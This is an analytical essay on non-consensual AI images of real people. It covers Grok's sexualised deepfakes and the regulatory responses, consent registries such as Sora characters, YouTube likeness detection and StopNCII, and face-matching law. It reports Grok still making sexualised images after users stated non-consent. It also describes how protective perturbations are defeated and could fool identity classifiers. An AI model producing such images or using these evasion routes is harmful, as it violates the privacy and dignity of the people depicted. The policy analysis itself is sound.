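On 8 January xAI blocked @Grok from responding to requests for sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people and restricted its image generation to paying subscribers. It extended the block to the other versions of Grok on 14 January. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X also announced that @Grok would no longer let anyone, in any country, edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The company promised to block revealing clothing in pictures generated from scratch only where such pictures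 were illegal. xAI later improved its detection of minors and of requests to alter clothing.

These measures had some effect. AI Forensics found that the share of @Grok's pictures showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to under 10% by 13–14 January. If the number of other pictures stayed the same, the number showing people in minimal attire fell by roughly 90%. Refusals can't explain the whole drop, because the subscription rule also changed who could request pictures. Verified users made 22% of the pictures before the restriction and nearly all of them afterwards.

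X Corp., which runs X, gave the Commissioner a lower figure, a fall of about half in "unwanted sexual content violations". He replied that it was unclear which total had halved. xAI supplied no figures for its separate app and website, where AI Forensics found nudity and sexual activity in most of the 2,000 conversations it analysed.

Reports of failures continued through the year. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* described sexualised videos of well-known women. In September the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported that Grok was still generating banned content, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *X continues to host CSAM content*. (CSAM is child sexual abuse material.)

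The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters for findings that Grok still made sexualised pictures of people when users explicitly told it that the subjects had not consented. A filter normally has no way to detect a lack of consent, but here the users had stated it. The article does not give the number of attempts, so we can't calculate a failure rate.

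### The Canadian finding

PIPEDA defines personal information as information about an identifiable individual. The Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, held that a generated picture of a recognisable person meets this definition even if what it shows is false, because it appears to be about that person. A fake nude is therefore the personal information of the woman whose face it shows, even though a model generated the body.

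Under PIPEDA, the kind of consent a business needs depends on the circumstances. Dufresne required express consent for sexualised deepfakes because they are sensitive and can lead to blackmail or a lost job. He added that somebody who posts a holiday photograph wouldn't expect a stranger to turn it into a sexualised deepfake. X and xAI acknowledged that they had no process for obtaining consent from the people depicted.

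The companies argued that the user who writes the prompt, not the company, collects and uses the information, and does so for personal or artistic purposes that don't require consent under PIPEDA. Dufresne disagreed because the companies' own privacy policies state that they collect what users submit, and because they built the tool, host it and offer it commercially. He held them accountable for the pictures, whatever responsibility users also bore.

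He also found that the companies had broken a separate rule, which allows businesses to use personal information only for purposes a reasonable person would consider appropriate. He considered offering an image editor a legitimate business purpose, but not if the editor could undress people without their consent. The companies could have built in stronger safeguards before launch. In its privacy assessment, xAI had rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk, and it had not assessed @Grok separately, even though @Grok published its pictures automatically.

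Dufresne conceded that checking consent might be impractical on a social network or a freely available chatbot, but he did not accept this as an excuse, because the companies had created the difficulty themselves. He reasoned that a service that can't check consent needs safeguards that effectively stop the pictures. In practice, such a service would have to refuse to sexualise anyone, including adults who would have agreed.

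The investigation covered only sexualised deepfakes. A generated picture of a neighbour at a barbecue is also about an identifiable individual, so the first step of the reasoning seems to apply to it. But the picture is much less sensitive, and PIPEDA might accept a weaker form of consent for it, a question the finding leaves open.

X and xAI rejected the conclusions and said they were taking all reasonable steps. They declined Dufresne's recommendation to suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that its safeguards were sufficient, but they committed to annual independent audits, regular monitoring for sexualised deepfakes, a formal process for anticipating privacy problems, and quarterly reports with statistics. Dufresne classed the complaints as well-founded and unresolved because the companies had not yet shown that the new safeguards worked.

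The Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) noted in a news release that current law does not let him issue orders. He has asked Parliament for the power to do so and to impose fines.

### Open cases in Europe and the United States

British and EU regulators can impose larger penalties but had not reached a decision by early December 2026. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. It can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. On 14 October it narrowed the case to focus on illegal content. It had not yet issued the provisional notice required before a finding against X.

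The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. She argues that the reports should have covered it, because Grok is either part of X or a closely related system. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the same week as her article, and she questions whether new rules will help if regulators don't enforce the old ones.

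Both regulators have limited jurisdiction over Grok. Ofcom determined on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The British Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, provides search or produces pornography, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. AI Forensics noted in January that Grok's website and apps were outside the Digital Services Act. The "Edit Image" button sent X's users to that website. A platform regulator can therefore examine the button and the posts but may have less power over the service that made the edit. Canada's privacy law applied to both X and xAI because both handled the information.

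Data-protection authorities in Ireland and Britain have also opened cases, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026). Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok in January.

In the United States, California's attorney general began an investigation, and people depicted in the pictures have sued. Several plaintiffs allege that Grok created naked images from photographs of them as children (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*). xAI has also sued a user over child abuse material made with Grok (Masnick, 2026, on the blog Techdirt). That lawsuit is consistent with what the company told Dufresne about who is mainly responsible.

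### Muse Image

Meta's Muse Image raised the question of consent in a case that did not involve undressing. From 7 to 10 July 2026, its tagging feature let users depict any adult with a public Instagram account who had not opted out.

The consumer group Public Citizen called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy. The talent agency CAA wanted Meta to obtain "clear, documented consent" before anyone used a person's likeness. *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections* (Ray, 2026) reports that the agency had raised concerns on behalf of its clients. In its statement to Axios, CAA also asked that creators be able to restrict and monitor how people use their likenesses. SAG-AFTRA, the largest American actors' union, advised its members and all other Instagram users to opt out.

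Meta defended the generator by pointing to built-in protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people. Working protections of that kind would have prevented much of what happened on Grok. But they didn't address the critics' objection that Meta was making anyone's face available without asking, even for harmless pictures. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI laboratory, told Axios that the company was considering its next steps. The withdrawal came soon afterwards.

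Meta could have asked for consent beforehand more easily than X could. A photograph on X may show anyone, and X may have no way to contact them. A tag on Muse Image identified an Instagram account, so Meta could have sent its owner a request and waited for a reply. This would have given the account's owner a choice, but not the friends and children in the owner's photographs.

### When no provider remains to refuse

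Every measure xAI adopted in January depended on its control of the service, and a developer has no such control over a downloaded model.

Current downloadable models can also do much of what Grok's edit button did. Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1 accepts up to ten reference images and can edit a selected part of a picture, according to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*. Someone with a few photographs of a neighbour may no longer need to train a LoRA file on them to generate new pictures of that person. The developer can still set licence terms, and the law still applies to what the user publishes, but neither stops the computer from making the picture.

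For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found that the sites depicted 50 members, 46 of them women, in deepfake pornography or otherwise associated them with it. The sites hosted manipulated sexual pictures of eight members, all women. Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages, which combine a politician's biography or portrait with a link to an app that digitally undresses people.

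For some of the 50 politicians, the researchers found only search results that remained after a page had disappeared. Some of those pages may never have contained a picture, so the 50 is not a count of politicians with a fake picture online. Websites also rarely show which model made an image, so the audit can't establish how many came from downloadable models.

Shultz and colleagues want the EU's ban on undressing apps to cover gateway pages and the misuse of downloadable models. They would also impose duties on app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars. These businesses can't stop someone from using a model already on a laptop, but they can make undressing tools harder to find and less profitable.

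Websites that distribute models can also refuse to host those made to depict real people. Civitai, a major host of fine-tuned add-ons, banned such models in May 2025, whether they depict celebrities or private individuals. Covering private individuals is easier for a host than for an image filter, because an add-on made to depict one woman usually comes with her name and sample pictures, without which few people would find it. An uploader could still pass off a private individual as an invented character, and Civitai would have no photograph to compare with the samples.

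The ban also covers add-ons that their subjects have agreed to, such as an actor's model of himself. The number of these add-ons on Civitai could fall without people making fewer of them, because uploaders can move to another host or share files privately. A ban on models of particular people also doesn't cover general editing models like Qwen-Image 2.1.

### Refusing acts or refusing people

Under X's January rule, the service refuses a particular act, whoever is in the photograph, whereas a celebrity filter blocks requests involving people on a protected list, whatever the user wants to do with the picture. The table shows how each would work without technical errors.

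| Edit requested | Has the person agreed? | Service that refuses to undress anyone | Service that refuses people on a protected list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undress a neighbour | No | Refuses | Allows |
| Put the neighbour at a barbecue | No | Allows | Allows |
| Undress a listed singer | No | Refuses | Refuses |
| Put the singer at a barbecue | No | Allows | Refuses |
| Show an unlisted swimwear model in a new bikini, at her own request | Yes | Refuses | Allows |
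| Make the singer's own licensed concert poster | Yes | Allows | Refuses |

If the aim is to follow consent, each service gets three of the six right, but their mistakes aren't equally serious. The first inconveniences a swimwear model and allows two harmless-looking pictures that nobody agreed to, while the second produces a picture of the neighbour undressed. Since so few of Grok's pictures showed recognisable public figures, refusing the act would have prevented far more harm than blocking any list of famous people.

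A service can also refuse to depict an act without using face recognition, so it doesn't have to store anyone's face, and face matchers' different error rates for women or for people born in East Asia don't matter. It still has to recognise the act, and a classifier for revealing clothing will make mistakes too.

Choosing which acts to refuse is harder. AI Forensics argues that laws focused on sexually explicit pictures miss other intimate harms, such as an edit that removes a Muslim woman's hijab. Some of the degrading edits that Bouchaud found also had nothing to do with nudity. A service could add removing a hijab to its list, but uncovering the hair of a woman who wears a scarf only in winter might be an ordinary edit, and the picture alone may not show which case it is.

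A service that applied both rules would refuse five of the six requests in the table, including the two that the person had agreed to, and would still allow the one showing the neighbour at the barbecue. To do better, it would need information about what each person had agreed to.

### Incidents without a denominator

Incident reports mostly describe requests that succeeded, so they can't show how often a model refuses. If the CCDH's three million pictures came from 3.3 million requests, Grok refused about 9% of the requests, but if they came from 30 million, it refused 90%. The harm to the people in the pictures would be the same in both cases, though the filter would be far more effective in the second.

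Reports from victims are an even smaller sample. By 6 March, X had removed 126 posts in response to reports from users in Canada. That number depends on someone finding a picture, recognising the person and complaining, so it is a poor measure of how many pictures showed Canadians.

Comparisons between companies have a similar weakness. In *Grok'd*, the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a research group, says that ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana have been "far less visibly abused at scale", and suggests that even basic safeguards can work. That is plausible, since both refuse some sexual requests that Grok accepted. But @Grok posted its pictures in public, where researchers could collect thousands of them. Outsiders can't see an abusive picture made in a private chat unless somebody shares it.

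Auditors can avoid these problems because they know every request they send, including those the service refuses. Ofcom announced such an audit of X and Grok for February and March 2026, using accounts and devices it managed itself. The audits that X and xAI promised Canada should also include statistics on how well the safeguards work. Those statistics will concern sexualised deepfakes, so they would not show how often Grok makes non-sexual images of real people without their consent, such as a picture of a neighbour in handcuffs.

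## Consent registries in operation, and the people they leave out

A service can't know whether a user's neighbour minds being shown at a barbecue without a record of what he has agreed to. OpenAI's Sora went furthest in keeping such records, but its consent registry closed with the app in April 2026. YouTube now lets anyone with an account sign up to have the site searched for fakes of their face. This search covers only videos that have already been uploaded, so it doesn't stop generators from making fakes.

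### How Sora recorded permission

To appear in Sora videos, a person made a short recording of their face and voice in the app. OpenAI used the recording both to verify the person's identity and to capture their likeness as a "character", at first called a "cameo". Owners could let everyone, a small circle of friends or only themselves use the character in videos, GBH (2025) reported.

OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) says that owners could withdraw access to their character at any time, see every video that used it (including other people's unpublished drafts), and delete or report those videos. They could also set preferences, such as that the character always wear a fedora.

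Sora's default mattered more than any of these controls. At launch, OpenAI restricted uploads that showed photorealistic people and blocked depictions of real people who hadn't made a character. If the block worked, it protected even people who had never heard of the app. The system also didn't have to search a long list of faces, which would have produced false matches, because a user who chose a character had already identified the person.

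OpenAI required living people to opt in before users could depict them, but it did not require consent for historical figures. Some users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that his daughter Bernice King considered demeaning. In October 2025, OpenAI paused depictions of him and said that representatives and estates could ask it not to use a likeness, according to Fortune (2025).

The block on living people may not have worked well at first. After the actor Bryan Cranston led a protest, OpenAI and Hollywood organisations jointly announced "strengthened guardrails" for people who had not opted in, as Biometric Update reported.

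### Agreeing to appear

The journalist Katie Notopoulos chose the setting that let anyone use her character, then found that a stranger had made a video in which she appeared pregnant. His profile was full of videos of women with big pregnant bellies, and she recognised it as fetish content. The programmer Simon Willison quotes her account in *Sora might have a 'pervert' problem on its hands* and calls the problem intractable because he finds it hard to imagine a classifier that covers every fetish.

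Something similar happened to the influencer Jake Paul after he invited Sora's users to depict him. According to Tangermann's *Jake Paul Invites Users to Fake Him on Sora*, they made clips in which he came out as gay and gave makeup tutorials.

Both had agreed to appear, and the registry recorded that correctly. It also recorded who could use their likeness, but very little about how they could use it. The NO FAKES Act would require a licence to describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity, and a switch marked "everyone" doesn't describe any. Sora's filter for sexual content wouldn't necessarily help Notopoulos either, because a video of a clothed pregnant woman doesn't appear sexual when viewed on its own.

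OpenAI later offered a stricter setting that, according to its *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), limited major changes to the owner's appearance and kept characters out of embarrassing situations. The setting might have stopped the pregnancy video, though it would presumably also stop some harmless costumes.

A registry could go further and hold back each picture until the person in it approves. This would follow consent more closely than any classifier could, and it would suit someone whose friends make a few pictures a month. But an influencer who appears in 1,000 new videos a day would need almost three hours a day to review them at ten seconds each.

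### Opt-in and opt-out

OpenAI's opt-out list for its image models has the opposite default to Sora's characters. Joanne Jang, who led model behaviour at the company, explained the reasoning in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, on her blog reservoirsamples. OpenAI didn't want to decide who was "important enough" to protect, so it left the choice to the people depicted. A reader asked in the comments how this would work for "normal" figures.

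OpenAI can identify a film star in a prompt by name alone, but to enforce a private person's opt-out, it would need to know their face. The company doesn't appear to have published how many people have opted out, or what it does when an uploaded photograph shows one of them.

A simple model shows what the default does. Let p be the share of depicted people who would agree to the picture, and e the share who have recorded their choice. If willing and unwilling people are equally likely to record one, then:

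unwanted pictures allowed under opt-out = (1 − p)(1 − e)

welcome pictures refused under opt-in = p(1 − e)

Suppose that users ask for a million pictures of people, that 80% of the people shown would agree, and that 5% have recorded a choice. An opt-out registry would then allow 190,000 unwanted pictures, and an opt-in registry would refuse 760,000 welcome ones. These numbers are invented, but whenever few people have registered, the default decides nearly every case. Opt-out would do somewhat better than this in practice, because people who object have more reason to register.

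Mistakes under opt-in annoy the user, who notices them, while mistakes under opt-out harm the person depicted, who may never see the picture. That was the objection to Muse Image's opt-out default.

### YouTube's search for enrolled faces

YouTube's likeness detection is the most open face-matching scheme still running. On 7 December 2026 the company extended it to all account holders, including those without a channel, according to Prayoga (2026) in *YouTube Perluas Pendeteksi Deepfake, Kini Semua Pengguna Bisa Terlindungi*. Bell (2026) reported in *Anyone with a YouTube account can now enroll in its deepfake detection* that people can now enrol through the mobile app.

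To enrol with YouTube, a person submits a government-issued photo ID and a short video of their face. YouTube allows up to five days for verification. It computes a template, which is a face embedding or something very similar, from that video and any others the person has uploaded. It then searches each new upload once for enrolled faces. Rijo (2026), in *Likeness detection*, notes that it doesn't search older videos, so someone who enrols after finding a fake won't learn of copies already on the site.

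The system shows the enrolled person possible matches, which they can ask YouTube to remove. According to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026), a request doesn't guarantee removal, because YouTube allows parody and satire. Some matches are real footage, such as clips copied from the person's own channel. YouTube won't remove those on privacy grounds, though the person can file a copyright complaint.

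Since August 2026 a match can also lead to a "likeness claim", which can block a video completely. Rijo lists four grounds on which the uploader can dispute it:

- the person explicitly consented;
- the video is parody or satire, or serves the public interest;
- nobody altered the video or made it with AI;
- the claimed content does not appear in the video.

A face matcher can answer only the last of these questions. The others resemble those a court would have to ask under the NO FAKES Act, and YouTube gets the answers by asking the people involved. That is slow, but it uses information that no filter has when the content is generated.

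Few results have been published. YouTube has described the number of removal requests as "very small", according to the news site techyes. This could mean that fakes were rare, the search missed them, few people had enrolled, or most enrolled people didn't mind what they found. YouTube would have to publish the number of enrolled people, matches and known misses before anyone could tell these explanations apart.

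Enrolment also doesn't seem to protect anyone from Google's own image generators. YouTube promises to use the verification video only to check identity and set up likeness detection, unless the person agrees to help improve the detection models. That limit is sensible for privacy, but it means a Google image model may still edit a woman's photograph for a stranger, even though she has given Google her passport and a video of her face.

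TikTok launched a similar tool worldwide in November 2026, but only for politicians and accounts with many followers, according to CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026). A certified outside company verifies their identities, as Kitson (2026) reported in *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*.

### Agency vaults

Some talent agencies store their clients' likenesses. CAA, which also helped YouTube build its tool, has offered a vault for scans of clients' faces and bodies and recordings of their voices. A vault like this supports licensing, since a studio that wants a digital double of an actor can negotiate for an approved scan instead of making its own. An ordinary image generator isn't connected to the vault, so it can't look up what the actor has allowed.

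The NO FAKES Act's June text, the U.S. Senate committee's replacement for the May version, would also limit what an agency could do with the scans. The May version accepted a licence signed by a living adult's authorised representative, but the June text requires the adult's own signature. An agency could still store the scan and negotiate the price.

### Fingerprints of known files

StopNCII, run by the British charity SWGfL, works without matching faces. An adult who fears that somebody will share an intimate picture of them selects the file on their phone or computer. The browser computes a digital fingerprint of the picture and sends only the fingerprint, which participating companies compare with the files that people upload. The person doesn't have to show ID or provide a face template.

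For still pictures, StopNCII uses a method called PDQ, which shrinks the picture to a small grey square and measures 256 broad patterns of light and dark. For each pattern, it records a 1 if the value is above the median and a 0 if it isn't. Resizing or compressing the picture changes only a few of these bits, so PDQ's developers suggest treating two pictures as copies if they differ in at most 31 bits.

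Two unrelated pictures should differ in about half of the 256 bits, or 128. If the bits were independent, the standard deviation would be √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8, so a difference of 31 would be about 12 standard deviations below the average. False matches are therefore extremely rare even with a very long list, which cannot be guaranteed with any face matcher.

The same arithmetic is why fingerprints can't prevent someone from generating a new image. A new picture of the neighbour in handcuffs has its own pattern of light and dark, so its fingerprint will usually be very different from that of any earlier picture of him. He also can't register the fingerprint of a picture that doesn't exist yet. He could in principle register his holiday photographs so that generators would refuse them as reference images, but someone harassing him could use a different photograph or heavily crop a registered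 one.

Fingerprints work at scale for stopping copies. Microsoft announced in September 2024 that it had acted on 268,899 images in Bing's search results during a pilot with StopNCII's fingerprints. That figure doesn't measure how many people were protected or how many fakes were prevented.

### A directory of the dead

The NO FAKES Act would require the Copyright Office to keep a public directory of likeness rights, but only those of dead people. Heirs would have to register only when they renew the right. Before that, registration would be voluntary, so a missing entry wouldn't prove that a recently dead actor's likeness was free to use.

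A renewal notice must contain the dead person's name and the right holder's identity and contact details. The bill doesn't require a photograph, a face template or a list of permitted uses. A company could use the directory to find whom to ask about an actor who died 12 years ago, but it couldn't connect the directory to an identity classifier without collecting face images itself. The bill gives living people a right but doesn't provide a place to record how they wish to use it.

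| Scheme | Who can enrol | What it stores | When it acts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora characters | Users who recorded themselves | Face, voice and permissions | Before generation | Closed in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's image opt-out | Anyone the models can depict | Not published | When a user requests a picture | Announced in March 2025; no published figures |
| YouTube likeness detection | Account holders with photo ID | Face template, legal name, verification video | After upload | Running |
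| TikTok likeness detection | Politicians and accounts with many followers | Not published | After upload | Rolling out |
| CAA's vault | The agency's clients | Scans and voice recordings | When a client licenses a use | No published figures |
| StopNCII | Adults who have a copy of the intimate picture | Fingerprint of the file | After upload | Running |
| NO FAKES directory | Heirs and other holders of a dead person's rights | Names and contact details | Never; people look up entries | Proposed |

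### Why private individuals stay out

Some registries don't admit private individuals. TikTok's tool only accepts people who hold public office or have an audience, and CAA's vault only accepts people with an agent. YouTube began with celebrities and leading creators, then added politicians and journalists in March 2026, entertainers represented by agencies in April, and all adult creators in May. Everyone else had to wait until December. This order is defensible because famous people face more impersonation.

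Requiring proof of identity keeps others away. TechRadar reports that YouTube's demand for government ID "hasn't gone down well with creators". Some people have no suitable document, and verification can also fail when the name on an account's payment profile differs from the name on the ID, according to YouTube's help page. But a registry can hardly drop the requirement. If YouTube accepted a face without checking whose it was, a stalker could enrol his victim and receive a notice whenever she appeared in a new video.

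A person also has to enrol with each company separately. Sora's permissions applied only in Sora, and YouTube's template works only on YouTube. Somebody who wanted protection from ten services might have to submit their passport ten times, and people who run downloadable models would check none of the lists. One shared registry would cut the paperwork, but it would also gather millions of face templates in one place, and people can't change their face after a theft as they can a password.

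YouTube keeps the verification video, legal name and template for up to three years after the person last signed in, but deletes them sooner if the person leaves the scheme. A celebrity who finds a new fake every week may think this is a fair exchange, but a teacher who has never seen one is being asked to hand over the same data to prevent something that is unlikely to happen to them.

Most private individuals don't know that they are targets. The women whose photographs strangers edited on X had no reason to look for a registry beforehand. Easier enrolment would help people who are already worried, such as someone with an abusive former partner. It wouldn't do much for the rest, so a default that protects people who haven't enrolled is very important.

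### Scanning people who never enrolled

A face matcher has to scan everyone's face to find the people who have enrolled. To check a wedding video for one enrolled guest, YouTube has to scan the other guests' faces too. It discards the data on faces that don't match and says it can't identify those people. An image generator that checked uploads against a registry would also have to scan a photograph of a neighbour who hadn't enrolled.

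Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing biometric data to identify a person uniquely, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. A company's "legitimate interests" can justify ordinary processing under Article 6, but they are not an exception under Article 9. YouTube relies on consent for enrolled people and on legitimate interests for everyone else. Legitimate interests are enough only if the brief scan of an unenrolled person, such as a wedding guest, falls outside Article 9, presumably because it can't reveal who that person is.

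European regulators have taken a stricter view of a very similar case. In its 2020 guidelines on video devices, the European Data Protection Board describes a hypothetical hotel whose cameras recognise VIPs who have agreed to it. The Board considers the system unlawful unless all the other guests have consented, because the cameras have to scan them to find the VIPs. Guidelines don't bind courts, and a court might give more weight to the instant deletion. But on the Board's reasoning, a generator would need the neighbour's explicit consent to check whether he had refused to be depicted.

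Illinois has the best-known American law on consent for face scans, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. A company must inform people in writing and get a written release before it collects a scan of their face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 if a violation is negligent and $5,000 if it is reckless or intentional.

*Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024) concerned a man who had never used Facebook. His friends uploaded photographs of him, and Facebook computed a "face signature" from each face to compare with its users' templates. The Ninth Circuit rejected his claim under Illinois law because the signatures couldn't identify him. YouTube's scan-and-discard design fits this ruling well, and so would a generator's filter built the same way. But the Ninth Circuit is a federal court, and Illinois's own courts could read the state law differently.

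Storing a template of someone who never enrolled is much riskier, because the template exists to identify that person. To protect the neighbour without being asked, a company would first have to collect his face data, and in Illinois it would probably need his written release. In Europe, Article 5 of the AI Act also bans building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet. Together, these laws rule out the obvious way to build a protected list of everybody.

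A classifier that only detects whether a photograph shows a real person avoids most of these problems. It doesn't need a template or a list, so it is much harder to argue that it identifies anyone.

### Children

Face registries are least suited to children, who most clearly need protection. Until the December expansion, YouTube limited enrolment to people over 18, and no lower minimum age appears in the reports of that expansion. But its search scans the faces of everyone who appears in videos, including children.

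Letting parents enrol their children would create a large store of children's biometric data, which would quickly go out of date as the children's faces change. Parents may also disagree with each other or with the child, and some parents make the very images a registry is meant to block.

File fingerprints avoid the biometric problem. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American charity, runs a service called Take It Down for intimate pictures of people who were under 18 at the time. The service is separate from the federal act of the same name. It works much like StopNCII and, like it, can only stop copies of a file that somebody has already registered.

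For new images, a service can restrict what it makes from a photograph of any child. OpenAI did this when Sora began accepting photographs of people, with tighter rules for pictures that included children or young-looking people. GPT-4o's launch rule was stricter and barred all edits to realistic pictures of children. Either rule protects children whose parents have never heard of the service, but the stricter one also prevents harmless uses, such as a family making a Christmas card from a photograph of their children.

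### Requiring proof that the face is the user's own

A service could refuse every photograph of a real person unless the user proved that they were the person in it. The user would record a live video, and the program would compare it with the uploaded face. This protects the neighbour even though he isn't on any list. It also needs only one comparison per face, so false matches don't accumulate as they do when a face is checked against a long list.

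Face matching works fairly well, at least on clear photographs. Photographs taken at parties would be harder to match, and an identical twin would usually pass. A determined user might also substitute a generated video for the live camera feed.

The main objection is that the rule would forbid too much. Nobody could restore a photograph of a dead grandmother or brighten a wedding picture. A service could ask everyone in the picture to approve, but the larger the group, the less likely it is that everyone will answer. If each of six people had a 90% chance of answering a request, all six would answer only 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

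Sora started close to this rule, but in March 2026 OpenAI began to accept photographs of "family and friends". The change suggests that OpenAI thought the original restriction limited users too much, though the app closed about a month later.

### Taking the user's word for it

Under the March rule, a user who uploaded a picture of people had to attest that those people had consented. Attesting takes a second, needs no biometric data and allows most of the innocent uses that proof of identity would block. It may prompt a careless user to ask for consent, and it gives the company clear grounds to close the account of someone who lied.

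Requiring users to attest that they have consent can't stop those who lie, and OpenAI published no figures on how many attestations were false. It would have struggled to produce any, because a false attestation looks the same as a true one until the person depicted complains.

OpenAI compensated for weaker proof of consent by applying stricter content rules to videos made from uploaded photographs than to videos made with characters, whose owners had recorded themselves. This is sensible because it reduces the harm that users who lie about consent can do, while still letting a user animate a picture of a friend at a barbecue. However, a picture of a neighbour at his barbecue would be accepted on the same terms, whether or not he had agreed.

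A service could also message the friend and wait for a reply. A liar could supply a second phone number of his own, but that takes more effort than ticking a box.

### Matching faces without handing them over

People might enrol more readily if they didn't have to trust a company with their faces. Registries can't solve this by storing ordinary cryptographic hashes of face embeddings, because two photographs of the same person produce slightly different embeddings, and changing even one number in an embedding changes its hash completely.

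Homomorphic encryption lets a server measure how similar two face embeddings are without decrypting them. It allows addition and multiplication on encrypted numbers. If the embeddings are first scaled to length 1, calculating their cosine similarity takes only those two operations, so the server can produce an encrypted score. Whoever holds the key then decrypts the score and compares it with the threshold.

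In *Secure Face Matching Using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2018), Boddeti reported comparing encrypted faces in 0.01 seconds each, with little loss of accuracy. At that speed, checking one face against 10,000 people would take 100 seconds. In *HERS* (2020), Engelsma, Jain and Boddeti searched 100 million encrypted faces in about 500 seconds, or five millionths of a second each. Speed is therefore no longer a strong objection to encrypted matching against a list of moderate length.

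But somebody has to hold the key, and they could misuse it or have it stolen. Encryption also doesn't reduce the errors caused by the threshold, and people would still have to enrol and prove their identity.

Matching on the user's device suits the own-photograph rule better. Apple's Face ID already keeps its face template on the phone and sends apps only the result of the check. A phone could compare a live face with an uploaded photograph in the same way and send the image service a yes or a no. The service would have to rely on that answer, though, and a user who had modified the phone could make it send a yes every time.

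### Altering one's own photographs

People can also try to make their photographs useless to a generator before posting them. Protective software adds a faint pattern δ to a picture x, chosen to disrupt the model as much as possible. Against fine-tuning, for example, it searches for the δ that maximizes the model's training error L(x + δ) while keeping the change to every pixel below a small limit ε, so that people hardly notice it.

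This approach is the only one here that the neighbour could use on his own, because it needs no registry, passport or cooperation from any company. *Anti-DreamBooth* (Van Le et al., 2023) found that models fine-tuned on protected portraits produced badly distorted faces. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman et al., 2023) used a similar method to spoil edits of single photographs.

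Later attacks make this protection hard to rely on. Hönig and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, defeated several tools that protect artists' styles, using methods as simple as enlarging the picture with ordinary upscaling software. They studied artworks, not portraits, but the protective patterns are of the same general kind.

Timing also favours the attacker. A person has to choose the pattern when posting the picture, while the attacker can save the picture and wait for a model that the pattern doesn't affect. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit et al., 2021) makes this argument about similar protection against face recognition. The neighbour also can't alter the photographs he posted years ago, or the ones his friends post of him.

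Protective patterns could work against a registry, because some are meant to change the embedding that a face-recognition program computes. If the neighbour enrolled his face and also added such a pattern to his photographs, a generator's identity classifier might fail to recognise him in an upload and allow the request.
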